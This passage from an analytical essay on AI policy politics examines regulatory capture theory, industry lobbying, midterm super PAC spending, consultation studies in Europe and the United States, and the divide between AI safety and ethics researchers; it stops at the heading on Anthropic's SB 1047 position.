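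Stigler's theory doesn't easily explain moral campaigners, who often want the same rule as an industry but don't profit from it. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the FTC, explained such cases using the example of laws that ban Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to help those politicians. The two groups were aligned without needing to coordinate or even like each other.

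Moral campaigners care about a law's goal, while firms that profit from it care about its exact form. A law that effectively stopped people from drinking on Sundays would have pleased the Baptists and ruined the bootleggers. In AI policy, an audit might be the equivalent of the Sunday ban. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.025% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion, but 1% from one that earns $500 million. The larger company could welcome the audit for that reason alone. Some safety campaigners would prefer a moratorium on training, but that would stop the larger company from developing its next product.

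### What experts said about industry influence

Much of what companies do to influence policy leaves no public record, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who might have seen it. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewees saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

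| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as steering officials towards some risks and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding details of a model | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

A company can set the agenda without opposing anything. One interviewee said that announcements of voluntary safety policies "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation", because legislators then start from the companies' practices.

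Most interviewees feared weak rules or none at all, rather than the strict rules that keep competitors out in Stigler's model. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition. One of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars, and a $5 million audit would indeed add only 0.5% to that. Another said that developers weren't seeking such barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products. That reason is less convincing now, as OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning huge stock market flotations in 2026, according to WYSU (2026). A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them little and forces competitors to catch up.

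Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees partly through personal referrals, so the counts don't measure how common each channel is. The table of channels may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the level of influence. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for regulation, which makes it hard to agree when a policy has failed the public. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, is much less cautious. It identifies 249 instances of capture mechanisms and calls on policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. But these mechanisms are means of influence, and under the stricter definition they amount to capture only if they produce a harmful policy.

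Lobbying records give a sense of how much lobbying takes place, though they may not show which side a client took. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

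### Safety as a reason not to regulate

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how companies can use protective technology to reduce their legal burden. They borrow two categories, avoidance and change, from the legal scholar Tim Wu. Avoidance means taking an activity outside an existing rule. For instance, a developer might train a model on synthetic data and argue that privacy law doesn't apply because the data describe no real person. Change means influencing rules that legislators have yet to write, and Yew and Judge place safety evaluations in this category.

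Developers describe evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, and promise stronger safeguards if one does. But they also describe the science of evaluation as "nascent", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which claims of rigour justify relying on voluntary commitments, and claims of immaturity justify more research instead of binding rules. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have helped pay for that research by contributing to a fund that supports outside work on safety evaluations.

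The two descriptions can both be true. A test may be good enough to make a company pause and check, but too unreliable to be the basis for a fine. Yew and Judge's argument concerns how the technologies affect regulation, so it can't establish why a company adopted them. They don't claim that the technologies fail to protect people or that the companies' stated reasons are false. A company using a delaying tactic should also keep using it after the conditions that supposedly justify it have ended, but Anthropic had endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois by 2026. The AI Now Institute has better evidence of resistance in the case of California's SB 1047, which large parts of the industry fought even though the bill covered only a narrow class of models.

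### The evidence that companies send to regulators

If companies overwhelm officials with technical material, this should be visible in public consultations. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for it in comments on 40 federal AI-related proposals and requests for information, all of which had led to some government response. They started with 13,698 comments and removed attachments shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, sorted the commenters into six types, and compared how much each type cited in comments of the same length.

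Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters made 55% of self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses.

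This fits poorly with one version of the capture story, in which companies gain control by submitting more technical information than officials can assess. But only one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned information overload, whereas 15 mentioned agenda-setting, which can happen in informal conversation without any citations. A developer can also rely on its own authority. If it tells an agency that a test is impractical, officials may believe it because it builds the models, and a count of its citations would not capture that influence.

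Trade associations cited legal sources at about 3.3 times the rate of businesses and government sources at 2.3 times. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and their associations make the legal case. Because the researchers counted the two groups separately, the figures for businesses leave out some of the evidence that businesses pay for. The researchers also didn't examine what each citation was for or whether it changed a rule, and many of the proposals haven't led to regulation.

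### Two networks of political money

Campaign spending costs more than a comment, so it is better evidence of what donors want. In the 2026 midterm elections, AI money went mainly through two opposing networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give directly to candidates.

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, favours a single, light federal framework over state laws. According to Citation Needed, it passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Public First supports candidates who want stricter regulation. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it later that year (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

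The reported sums vary by source. Leading the Future said its network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. By April the network claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put the funds of Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the other network, at $80 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* is the source for most of the results below.

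| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Money raised | Over $140 million by April 2026, by its own count | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
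| Primary of Alex Bores, New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, but the Brockmans gave their own money, and OpenAI isn't among the named donors in these reports, so the contest shouldn't be treated as OpenAI against Anthropic. When Brockman planned to give another $25 million, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that he withdrew. Recording his first gift as OpenAI's would also be misleading because the company supported Illinois's audit law, which is the kind of state law that Leading the Future wants Congress to override. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, but its interests differ because it has a portfolio of AI companies to protect.

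Anthropic, by contrast, gave money as a company. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million. Scripps News later attributed half of the $80 million to Anthropic, which would be $40 million. NDTV Profit names Amodei himself as a funder, and any gift from him should go on the map as a separate tie. Meta also acted as a company when it launched its own super PAC, partly to counter state regulation. Because both networks include nonprofits, either donor list may be incomplete.

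Some larger donation figures in the press cover more than AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million in the election, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans $50 million. Attributing all of this money to AI policy would ignore the other reasons wealthy donors have for supporting a party.

Leading the Future's better success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 98% chance of winning and the other eight had even odds, about 43 would be expected to win even if the group changed no votes. Its most expensive general-election effort failed. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million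 backing Graham, who lost*, though NDTV Profit reports $4.1 million.

Bores wrote New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future made him its first target. He lost his June primary even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Public First also backed candidates who won House seats, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who was behind Colorado's AI law. In March, it helped Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, survive a primary.

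Both networks spent most of their money in primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, according to an Intercept analysis of federal records cited by HR NEWS. By then AI had become unpopular enough to make AI money a liability. An exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

Spending on a candidate's behalf is weak evidence of an alliance between the candidate and the donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Its first advertisement in Texas, for the congressional candidate Chris Gober, didn't mention AI. The spending shows that donors considered these candidates worth helping, and perhaps hoped for access to them, but not that the candidates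 had joined their side.

### Accusations of capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that Anthropic had supported exempting developers with annual revenue below $500 million from SB 53, a California law the company had endorsed.

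Amodei's reply is a fairly good answer to the charge about start-ups, because a company that wanted to burden them would have opposed the exemption. Anthropic could still have had the motive the congressional staffer described, since larger rivals would have to match what it already did. Sacks offered no evidence of intent.

Opponents of regulation face the same accusation. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies calls Trump's primary AI adviser, Sacks, "a representative of Big Tech". Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* points out that Andreessen's campaign against regulation benefits his firm's AI investments. Yandle's theory fits this side just as well, with sincere believers in open-source software as the Baptists and investors as the bootleggers.

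Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies, including Andreessen Horowitz, that accuse others of regulatory capture when the accusation serves their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as a reason not to have a central AI regulator. It warns that lawyers, media companies, schools and hospitals could also try to use such a regulator against a technology that threatens them. Nearly everyone in the dispute therefore has something to gain, so interest alone does little to explain an actor's position.

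### Telling belief from interest

Support for a rule that would hurt the supporter is better evidence. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{belief}\mid\text{support})}{P(\text{interest}\mid\text{support})}=\frac{P(\text{support}\mid\text{belief})}{P(\text{support}\mid\text{interest})}\times\frac{P(\text{belief})}{P(\text{interest})}$$

where "belief" means that conviction drives the company's position and "interest" that profit does. Suppose a researcher starts by thinking the two equally likely. If the company would certainly support a profitable rule either way, its support leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If it would support a costly rule with probability 0.6 out of belief and 0.1 out of interest, its support raises the odds to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%.

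It is hard to establish that a company would be worse off with a rule than without it, because the rule's effects on competitors and reputation also count. A required audit that costs a laboratory $5 million may still benefit the laboratory if it costs a rival $50 million or reassures customers.

Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 may be evidence that it acted from belief rather than material interest, because the bill's liability shield would have protected Anthropic too. Its conflict with the US Department of Defense may also be evidence of this. The department designated the company a supply chain risk in a dispute that raised the question of whether language models should be used in lethal autonomous weapons. A judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, 2026, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. A purely commercial company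 would normally avoid such a fight with a government customer. But Anthropic may not have expected the designation, and its stance may have attracted staff and customers. I think both cases count somewhat in favour of belief, though neither comes close to the 6 to 1 ratio in the example.

Opponents of state laws could face a similar test. Leading the Future objects to a patchwork of state rules and wants a federal framework. If the group's donors object mainly to the patchwork, they should accept a national law as strict as New York's or California's, but if they mainly want to avoid the cost of regulation, they should oppose that law too.

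A change in who bears the burden would be even more informative. If a company supported audits while it led the industry, and kept supporting them after it fell behind and they became a burden, the interest-based explanation would be much weaker. The researcher could still save it by deciding afterwards that the company's real interest was goodwill. To rule that out, the researcher needs to list the interests that count before the company takes its position.

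## Do companies and critics each form a single camp?

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over liability in Illinois, and the groups that wrote to the Senate together in September 2026 rarely campaign on the same issues. Neither case fits the common picture of AI politics as industry against civil society. That picture would be about right if material interest explained everything, because companies bear the cost of regulation and charities usually don't. Public consultations help to show whether the Illinois and Senate cases are exceptions, since hundreds or even thousands of people and organisations comment on the same proposal at once.

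### Two readings of one European consultation

Between February and June 2020, the European Commission consulted the public on its White Paper on AI, which set out options for the law that became the EU's AI Act. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed the questionnaire responses in *AI Regulation in the European Union*. They began with 1,216 responses and removed those from private citizens, respondents outside the EU and anyone who hadn't given an identity, which left 505 organisations.

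The respondents did most of the coding themselves by rating six worries about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, and six possible mandatory requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight, from 1 to 5. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of six ratings and estimated the typical score for each type of organisation.

| Type of organisation | Number | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
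|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs, including consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted laxer rules, and the differences are too large to attribute to chance. The gap was also wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, as would be expected if businesses' views follow their interests. A business's predicted concern score falls from about 4.1 in the country with the weakest sector to about 3.8 in the country with the strongest.

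Still, a score of 4.18 out of 5 is far from opposition to regulation. Averages also don't show how much two groups overlap. Suppose that 72% of NGOs give the requirements a 5 and 28% give them a 4, while 40% of businesses give a 5, 38% a 4 and 22% a 3. The averages would still be 4.72 and 4.18, but a randomly chosen business would score the requirements at least as high as a randomly chosen NGO about half the time.

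The written comments contain sharper disagreements. The European arm of CCIA, the trade association that later opposed Illinois's audit bill, warned that strict liability would discourage innovation. PICUM, an NGO that defends undocumented migrants, wanted a trusted outsider to check compliance instead of relying on self-regulation. None of the six requirements in the index concerned who should check compliance, so two organisations could give identical ratings and still disagree about audits.

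The study's main weakness is that it treats business as a single category. Tallberg and colleagues did this to compare profit-making with non-profit actors, but it means they could not have found a split among companies. The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

Lake (2026) studied the same consultation without sorting the organisations first in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis from Leiden University. The thesis has not been peer reviewed, so it deserves less weight than its detail might suggest. Lake kept 326 of the 440 position papers that respondents submitted and dropped the rest because they were too short or not in English.

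Lake listed trigger words for themes such as fundamental rights, competitiveness and certification. Lake then used software to search every sentence for these words and build a profile of how much each organisation emphasised each theme. K-means clustering sorted the profiles into groups so that each profile was as close as possible to its group's average. The researcher sets the number of groups in this method, and Lake chose six.

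| Cluster, largest first | Main themes | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Technical governance | Standards, certification, risk assessment | Companies and academic institutions above all, with NGOs, business associations and public authorities |
| Rights | Discrimination, fundamental rights, democratic accountability | 43.5% NGOs; academic institutions and businesses about 14.5% each |
| Innovation and competitiveness | Support for new firms, test environments | Start-ups, innovation networks, business associations, some public bodies |
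| General or mixed | No dominant theme | A fairly even mix |
| Industry | Proportionality, legal certainty, feasible compliance | 41.9% companies, 27.9% business associations |
| Medical and sectoral safety | Patient safety, fit with existing medical rules | Medical associations, health technology firms, patient groups |

The clusters cut across types of organisation, as Lake concludes, but an organisation's type still matters a lot for which cluster it falls into. Companies and their associations make up about 70% of the industry cluster, compared with 40% of the organisations that Tallberg and colleagues studied, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ. The two studies are compatible if being a business influences what an organisation says without determining it.

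The trigger words are the weak point of the thesis, because they identify the subject of a sentence but not the speaker's view of it. One rule classified a sentence under belief in markets and competitiveness because it named the Catalan Competition Authority. Another classified a request by the biometrics company Idemia, which wanted citizens to hear about the benefits of facial recognition, under biometrics and surveillance. A warning about the same technology could be classified under that theme too. Two members of a cluster may therefore be opponents who often discuss the same subject.

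The number of clusters is also debatable. By one standard measure, the groups separate better with fewer than six clusters, and Lake accepts that the data have no single natural division. The body of the thesis reports that the rules matched about 9% of sentences, but figures in its appendix imply about half. The language filter may also have affected some actors more than others, since one of the papers it removed was a German one from the Austrian trade union federation.

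Lake then compared each cluster's themes with the White Paper and with the final Act. Between the White Paper and the Act, similarity fell least for the technical governance cluster, more for the rights cluster, and most for the industry and innovation clusters. Any binding law has to assign duties and set up supervisors, so it will resemble the papers of organisations that write about these subjects, whoever persuaded the legislators. The larger fall for the industry and innovation clusters therefore doesn't by itself show that business was defeated. Lake makes much the same point and calls the process institutional filtering.

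### Talking past each other in Germany

For *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone hand-coded 6,421 German statements about AI from 2017 to 2019. A 2018 government consultation on the national AI strategy supplied 3,762 of them, Bundestag debates 2,081 and two newspapers 578. For each statement, they recorded the speaker, the organisation and the policy issue it connected with AI, such as health, labour or civil rights. They then drew networks linking actors to issues and highlighted the strongest links.

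In the consultation, firms, business associations and scientists all connected AI mainly with technology, government operations and domestic commerce. Firms and business associations also shared a strong interest in education. Citizen groups were less active, and Lemke and colleagues saw no strong opposition between these groups and business. The two sides mostly did not engage with each other's points because they concentrated on different policy fields, although both raised AI's effects on work and welfare.

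Among the European respondents to the White Paper, academic institutions scored closer to NGOs than to businesses on both measures, but in Germany scientists appear beside industry. The German state, science and industry have long made research policy together, which may explain part of the difference. But much of it probably comes from the coding, because a professor who wants public money for AI research and one who wants firms to stop steering that research would both be coded as linking AI with technology.

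The study's main weakness is that Lemke and colleagues recorded which issue an actor raised but not which side it took, so they could not have found two camps arguing over the same question. In the dispute over software patents, the coders did record each speaker's side, and they found that the two coalitions clashed over the same subjects. It is unclear whether German business and citizen groups really avoided each other's subjects or whether finer categories would have revealed a disagreement.

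Government, like business, was not a single camp. In the newspapers, the health ministry discussed AI only in relation to health and the transport ministry only in relation to transport, while the justice ministry concentrated on civil rights. The chancellery and the ministries for labour and economic affairs linked several fields. The opposition parties also discussed AI in terms of their usual subjects, such as the environment for the Greens and crime for the far-right AfD. An alliance with "the German government" could therefore be an alliance with one ministry, hardly noticed by the others.

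### Divided companies in the United States

In February 2025, the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and later published 10,068 of them. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of these closely and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash classify the full set. The model labelled each commenter as Big Tech, Small Tech or civil society, and assigned each one up to two of six worldviews that Carvão and others had defined in earlier work. Accelerationists want speed and few rules, responsible AI advocates want fairness and documentation, and open AI innovators want models and data that anyone can use. The other three are safety advocates, who fear catastrophes, supporters of public interest AI, who stress rights and equity, and national security hawks.

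The close reading is the more useful half of the study, because it shows large companies asking for incompatible things.

| Claim | In favour | Opposed, or preferring something voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law should override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investor General Catalyst | The Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed to the states' work on fairness |
| Some tests or audits should be mandatory | Anthropic, for national security risks; the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, for bias | IBM, ServiceNow, Johnson & Johnson |
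| Export controls should cover some model weights | Anthropic | Meta, Cloudflare |

Carvão and colleagues describe OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as mostly accelerationist. Microsoft and IBM, which sell to other businesses, emphasise trust and documentation more, and venture capital firms were the most hostile to rules of any kind. Anthropic was the main exception to industry's silence about safety. These differences follow business models fairly closely. Meta publishes its models' weights, and Cloudflare also favours free trade in open-source models, so controls on weights would limit something both companies value.

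Anthropic and a civil rights organisation appear together in the second row of the table only because the claim is worded broadly. A law could meet either one's request without meeting the other's. Narrower wording would separate them from each other and from most of industry.

Worldview labels can also group organisations that have little in common. Carvão and colleagues count Intel as a safety advocate alongside Anthropic, largely because Intel recommended security features built into chips, which a chip maker has an obvious commercial reason to do. Another source of error was the instruction to Gemini to treat any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition as the work of a national security hawk. The request for comments followed from an executive order about American leadership in AI, so a commenter who repeated the government's language out of politeness could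 be labelled a hawk.

In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo assigned the same type of organisation about 99% of the time and the same worldview about 85% of the time. Carvão and colleagues then refined the instructions. If the models had still disagreed on worldview 15% of the time, the second model would have given a different worldview to over 1,400 of the 9,583 comments the researchers kept. Both models can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a label is accurate.

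The most serious problem is the definition of civil society. It covers 9,318 comments, or 97% of the total, because it includes private individuals, governments, trade associations, and large companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan and PepsiCo. The US Chamber of Commerce therefore counts as civil society in the computer analysis. Any contrast between industry and civil society in those figures mainly compares a few hundred technology firms and investors with everyone else. The paper's findings about the demands of rights groups and universities rest on 11 comments that its authors chose. It is a working paper and has not been formally reviewed.

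Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, analysed the same comments but treated individuals as a separate group. They used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to compare the topics raised by individuals, academics, companies and others. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI was affecting people's lives, while the other groups were more concerned with its development. On this evidence, the main division is between individuals and organisations, with universities on the same side as companies.

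Karakanta and colleagues also found that the finished Action Plan mostly took up the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less space to those of individuals. Industry influence could explain this, but the government and the companies may also have agreed from the start, since the order behind the plan had called for removing barriers to American AI leadership before anybody commented. As in the German study, comparing topics also doesn't show who supports what.

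The result in Europe was the opposite, since the industry cluster there drifted furthest from the official text. One possible reason is that the European text is a law and the American one is a strategy. Officials can copy a company's hopes for growth into a strategy almost word for word, but when writing a law they have to turn those hopes into duties or leave them out. Researchers comparing business influence in Brussels and Washington should therefore use a law from each.

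Who comments also depends on how a government asks for comments. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares consultations in three countries and finds that the mix of respondents varied a lot, partly because outreach and consultation design differed. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses and firms 24%. If a government writes mainly to trade associations, it will hear mostly from businesses, and a map of the responses will make the public look indifferent.

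### Safety and ethics researchers

Critics of AI companies also have a well-known division between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. The safety side has its own funders, forums and career paths, so a social divide is plausible.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measures how researchers divide between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They scored each paper by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list, so a pure safety paper scores 1 and a pure ethics paper 0. They then scored each author on all their papers together and left out those with only one paper, which reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564. Of these, 1,233 had written only about safety, 1,003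 only about ethics, and 2,328 about both.

The main result is that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined two people on the same side, a measure of homophily (the tendency to associate with similar people). The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The labels partly produce this result, because any paper two co-authors share counts towards both of their scores. A researcher who has written only safety papers cannot have a co-author who has written only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both. Suppose researchers paired up without regard to subject and each pair tossed a coin to decide whether to write about safety or ethics. If nobody wrote a second paper, every pair would match and homophily would be 100%, although nobody had avoided anyone. Leaving out authors with a single paper weakens this effect but doesn't remove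 it. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among authors to check that the result wasn't due to chance, but this test can't detect the problem because shuffling also breaks the connection between the labels of people who wrote the same paper.

A second network in the same study largely avoids the difficulty. It links papers that share an author, and each paper gets its label from its own keywords. Homophily falls to 71.2%, and only 46.5% of the links from safety papers lead to other safety papers, while more than half lead to ethics papers.

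The published percentages also allow a comparison with chance. Let $a$ be the number of safety–safety links, $b$ the number of ethics–ethics links and $c$ the number of links between the sides. Then

$$\frac{a}{a+c}=0.465,\qquad \frac{b}{b+c}=0.616,\qquad \frac{a+b}{a+b+c}=0.712$$

The third equation follows from the first two, which suggests that the researchers assigned mixed papers to one side or the other. The first two also imply that safety papers account for 39% of all link ends and ethics papers for 61%. If papers were linked at random, about $0.39^2+0.61^2$, or 52%, of the links would join papers on the same side. Dividing the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, as Cohen's kappa does for agreement between coders, gives (0.71 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.40, which indicates a real division but far from complete separation. The same calculation for the network of authors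 gives 0.66.

Roytburg and Miller interpret the difference between the networks another way: they think the researchers really are segregated, and that a few people who write with both sides make the literature look more integrated than it is. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities. With shuffled labels, the figure is still 52.9%, so most of the concentration arises because a few prolific academics in any field write with many others. This also explains the network's fragility. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 50 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1% fell to 13.2%, compared with 14.1% under shuffled labels.

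It is hard to tell how many people work across the two fields. Just over half of the 4,564 authors are classed as mixed, but a single keyword from the other field's list is enough for that label. A safety researcher who once mentioned fairness would qualify without ever having worked with an ethics researcher.

The reasons for the division are clearer than its size. Many on the ethics side think that speculation about catastrophe takes money and attention from people AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller disagree with both sides, arguing that nobody has to choose between safety and ethics because the two fields share technical problems. Ethics researchers who want transparent decisions and safety researchers who study what happens inside a model are both trying to make opaque systems understandable. The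 newsletter Transformer made a political version of this argument when it wrote in a headline that the fight between ethics and safety "misses the real enemy".

Both sides can be right. The fields may well compete for research money and public attention, which are limited, but they need not compete for votes on a bill, since a legislator can support one audit for catastrophic risks and another for discrimination. Joint letters and testimony are better evidence of political alliances than co-authorship data, which would not show an alliance between two groups that sign the same letter but never write a paper together.

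### Opposition from the wider public

Many people who object to AI belong to neither research community. Carvão and colleagues found 463 comments on the Action Plan to which the model could assign only one worldview. Few contained detailed proposals. The commenters described AI as a theft of creative work, or feared for jobs, the environment and national security, and some wanted development to stop.

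The study probably understates this opposition. The researchers had the model discard 485 comments that it classified as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that called AI a scam with no place in America's future. This filter is reasonable in a study of policy proposals, but it leaves some of the most hostile people off a map of alliances, even though they can vote against a candidate without having a proposal.

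These complaints come from organised groups that seldom work together. Unions want protection for workers, and in 2020 one European union body asked the EU to ban systems that make decisions about workers but cannot be explained. Environmentalists can object to the resources AI uses. Social conservatives such as Steve Bannon and the Institute for Family Studies distrust technology companies. Defenders of state powers dislike any federal law that would stop states from making their own rules. Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, supported state rules on AI even though a pro-industry super PAC backed him.

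The critics could all tell much the same story, in which a few companies are imposing a technology on everyone else and governments should be able to restrain those companies. That would make the critics a discourse coalition. Evidence that they also coordinate is patchy, though consumer, family and AI safety organisations did agree on the text of the September 2026 letter to the Senate.

The wider coalition would come under strain if Congress offered strict national safety standards in return for overriding all state AI laws. A safety organisation might accept, because the most dangerous models would face the same rules everywhere. Members mainly concerned with the power of the states would have to refuse, and a union might also refuse if the standards did not cover the workplace. The coalition looks united as long as federal proposals are both weak and preemptive, because its members can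 then reject them for different reasons.

### Splits that survive a change of method

The studies of consultations are not fully independent, because some of them share data. Tallberg et al. and Lake both used the European Commission's 2020 consultation, and Carvão et al. and Karakanta et al. both used the comments on the Action Plan. Agreement between two studies of the same comments confirms their coding, but it doesn't show that a different set of people would have answered the same way.

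In both the European and American data, businesses on average want lighter or more voluntary rules than NGOs do. The European respondents scored themselves, and the American evidence comes from a close reading of comments, so the difference probably doesn't depend on a coder's choices. Splits among companies also look real. Anthropic and Meta made opposite requests about model weights in signed documents, which can be seen without any clustering method. Such splits disappear only when a researcher puts all businesses into one category beforehand.

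The gap between individuals and organisations is less certain, because it comes from a single American consultation and appears only when individuals are given their own category. The division between safety and ethics researchers is probably also real, but its size depends heavily on whether the network links people or papers.

The number of camps a study reports is largely the researcher's decision, so it isn't evidence of how many sides the dispute has. Tallberg and colleagues compared business with everyone else because their theory concerned profit. Lake found six clusters after specifying that number, and Carvão and colleagues found six worldviews because they had given the model a list of six.

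## Do the same alliances hold from one AI bill to the next?

A consultation captures opinions about one document at one time. If OpenAI and Google are allies in any useful sense, they should also take the same side on later bills. Checking this requires following the same actors through several disputes and recording what each one said at the time. The eight actors followed here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the investor Andreessen Horowitz, the trade association Chamber of Progress, the Future of Life Institute, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions.

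### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, test their models before and after release, and be able to shut them down completely. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March 2024 version, which would also have created a state body to oversee developers and imposed duties on firms that supplied computing power. An Assembly committee later proposed requiring outside audits from 2028. Economic Security California Action was one of the bill's cosponsors, the Californian term for organisations that promote a bill.

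More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* cites a Senate analysis that counted more than three opponents for every supporter. This tally is a poor guide to opinion in the state because it counts Google and a start-up with five employees as one opponent each. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Pluribus News that venture capital firms had activated a network of AI companies, although polls showed broad public support for safety rules. Klein was not neutral, since his institute backed the bill, but his account is plausible. If one investor persuades 20 companies in its portfolio to write in, the tally rises by 20.

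Eminent researchers were divided over SB 1047. Fortune (2024) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the supporters, and Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Meta's Yann LeCun among the critics. Industry was also divided. Elon Musk gave the bill a tepid endorsement, and the AI developer Imbue wrote a letter in favour, which the campaign page *Support for SB 1047* quotes. Imbue said it might develop covered models in the future, so the bill would not have burdened it much at first.

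Some opponents wanted the bill amended, while others wanted it defeated. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, an Assembly analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), issued with other associations, claimed that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill and called for a national approach. By the end of August, Google, OpenAI and Meta all publicly opposed the bill.

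### What Anthropic wrote

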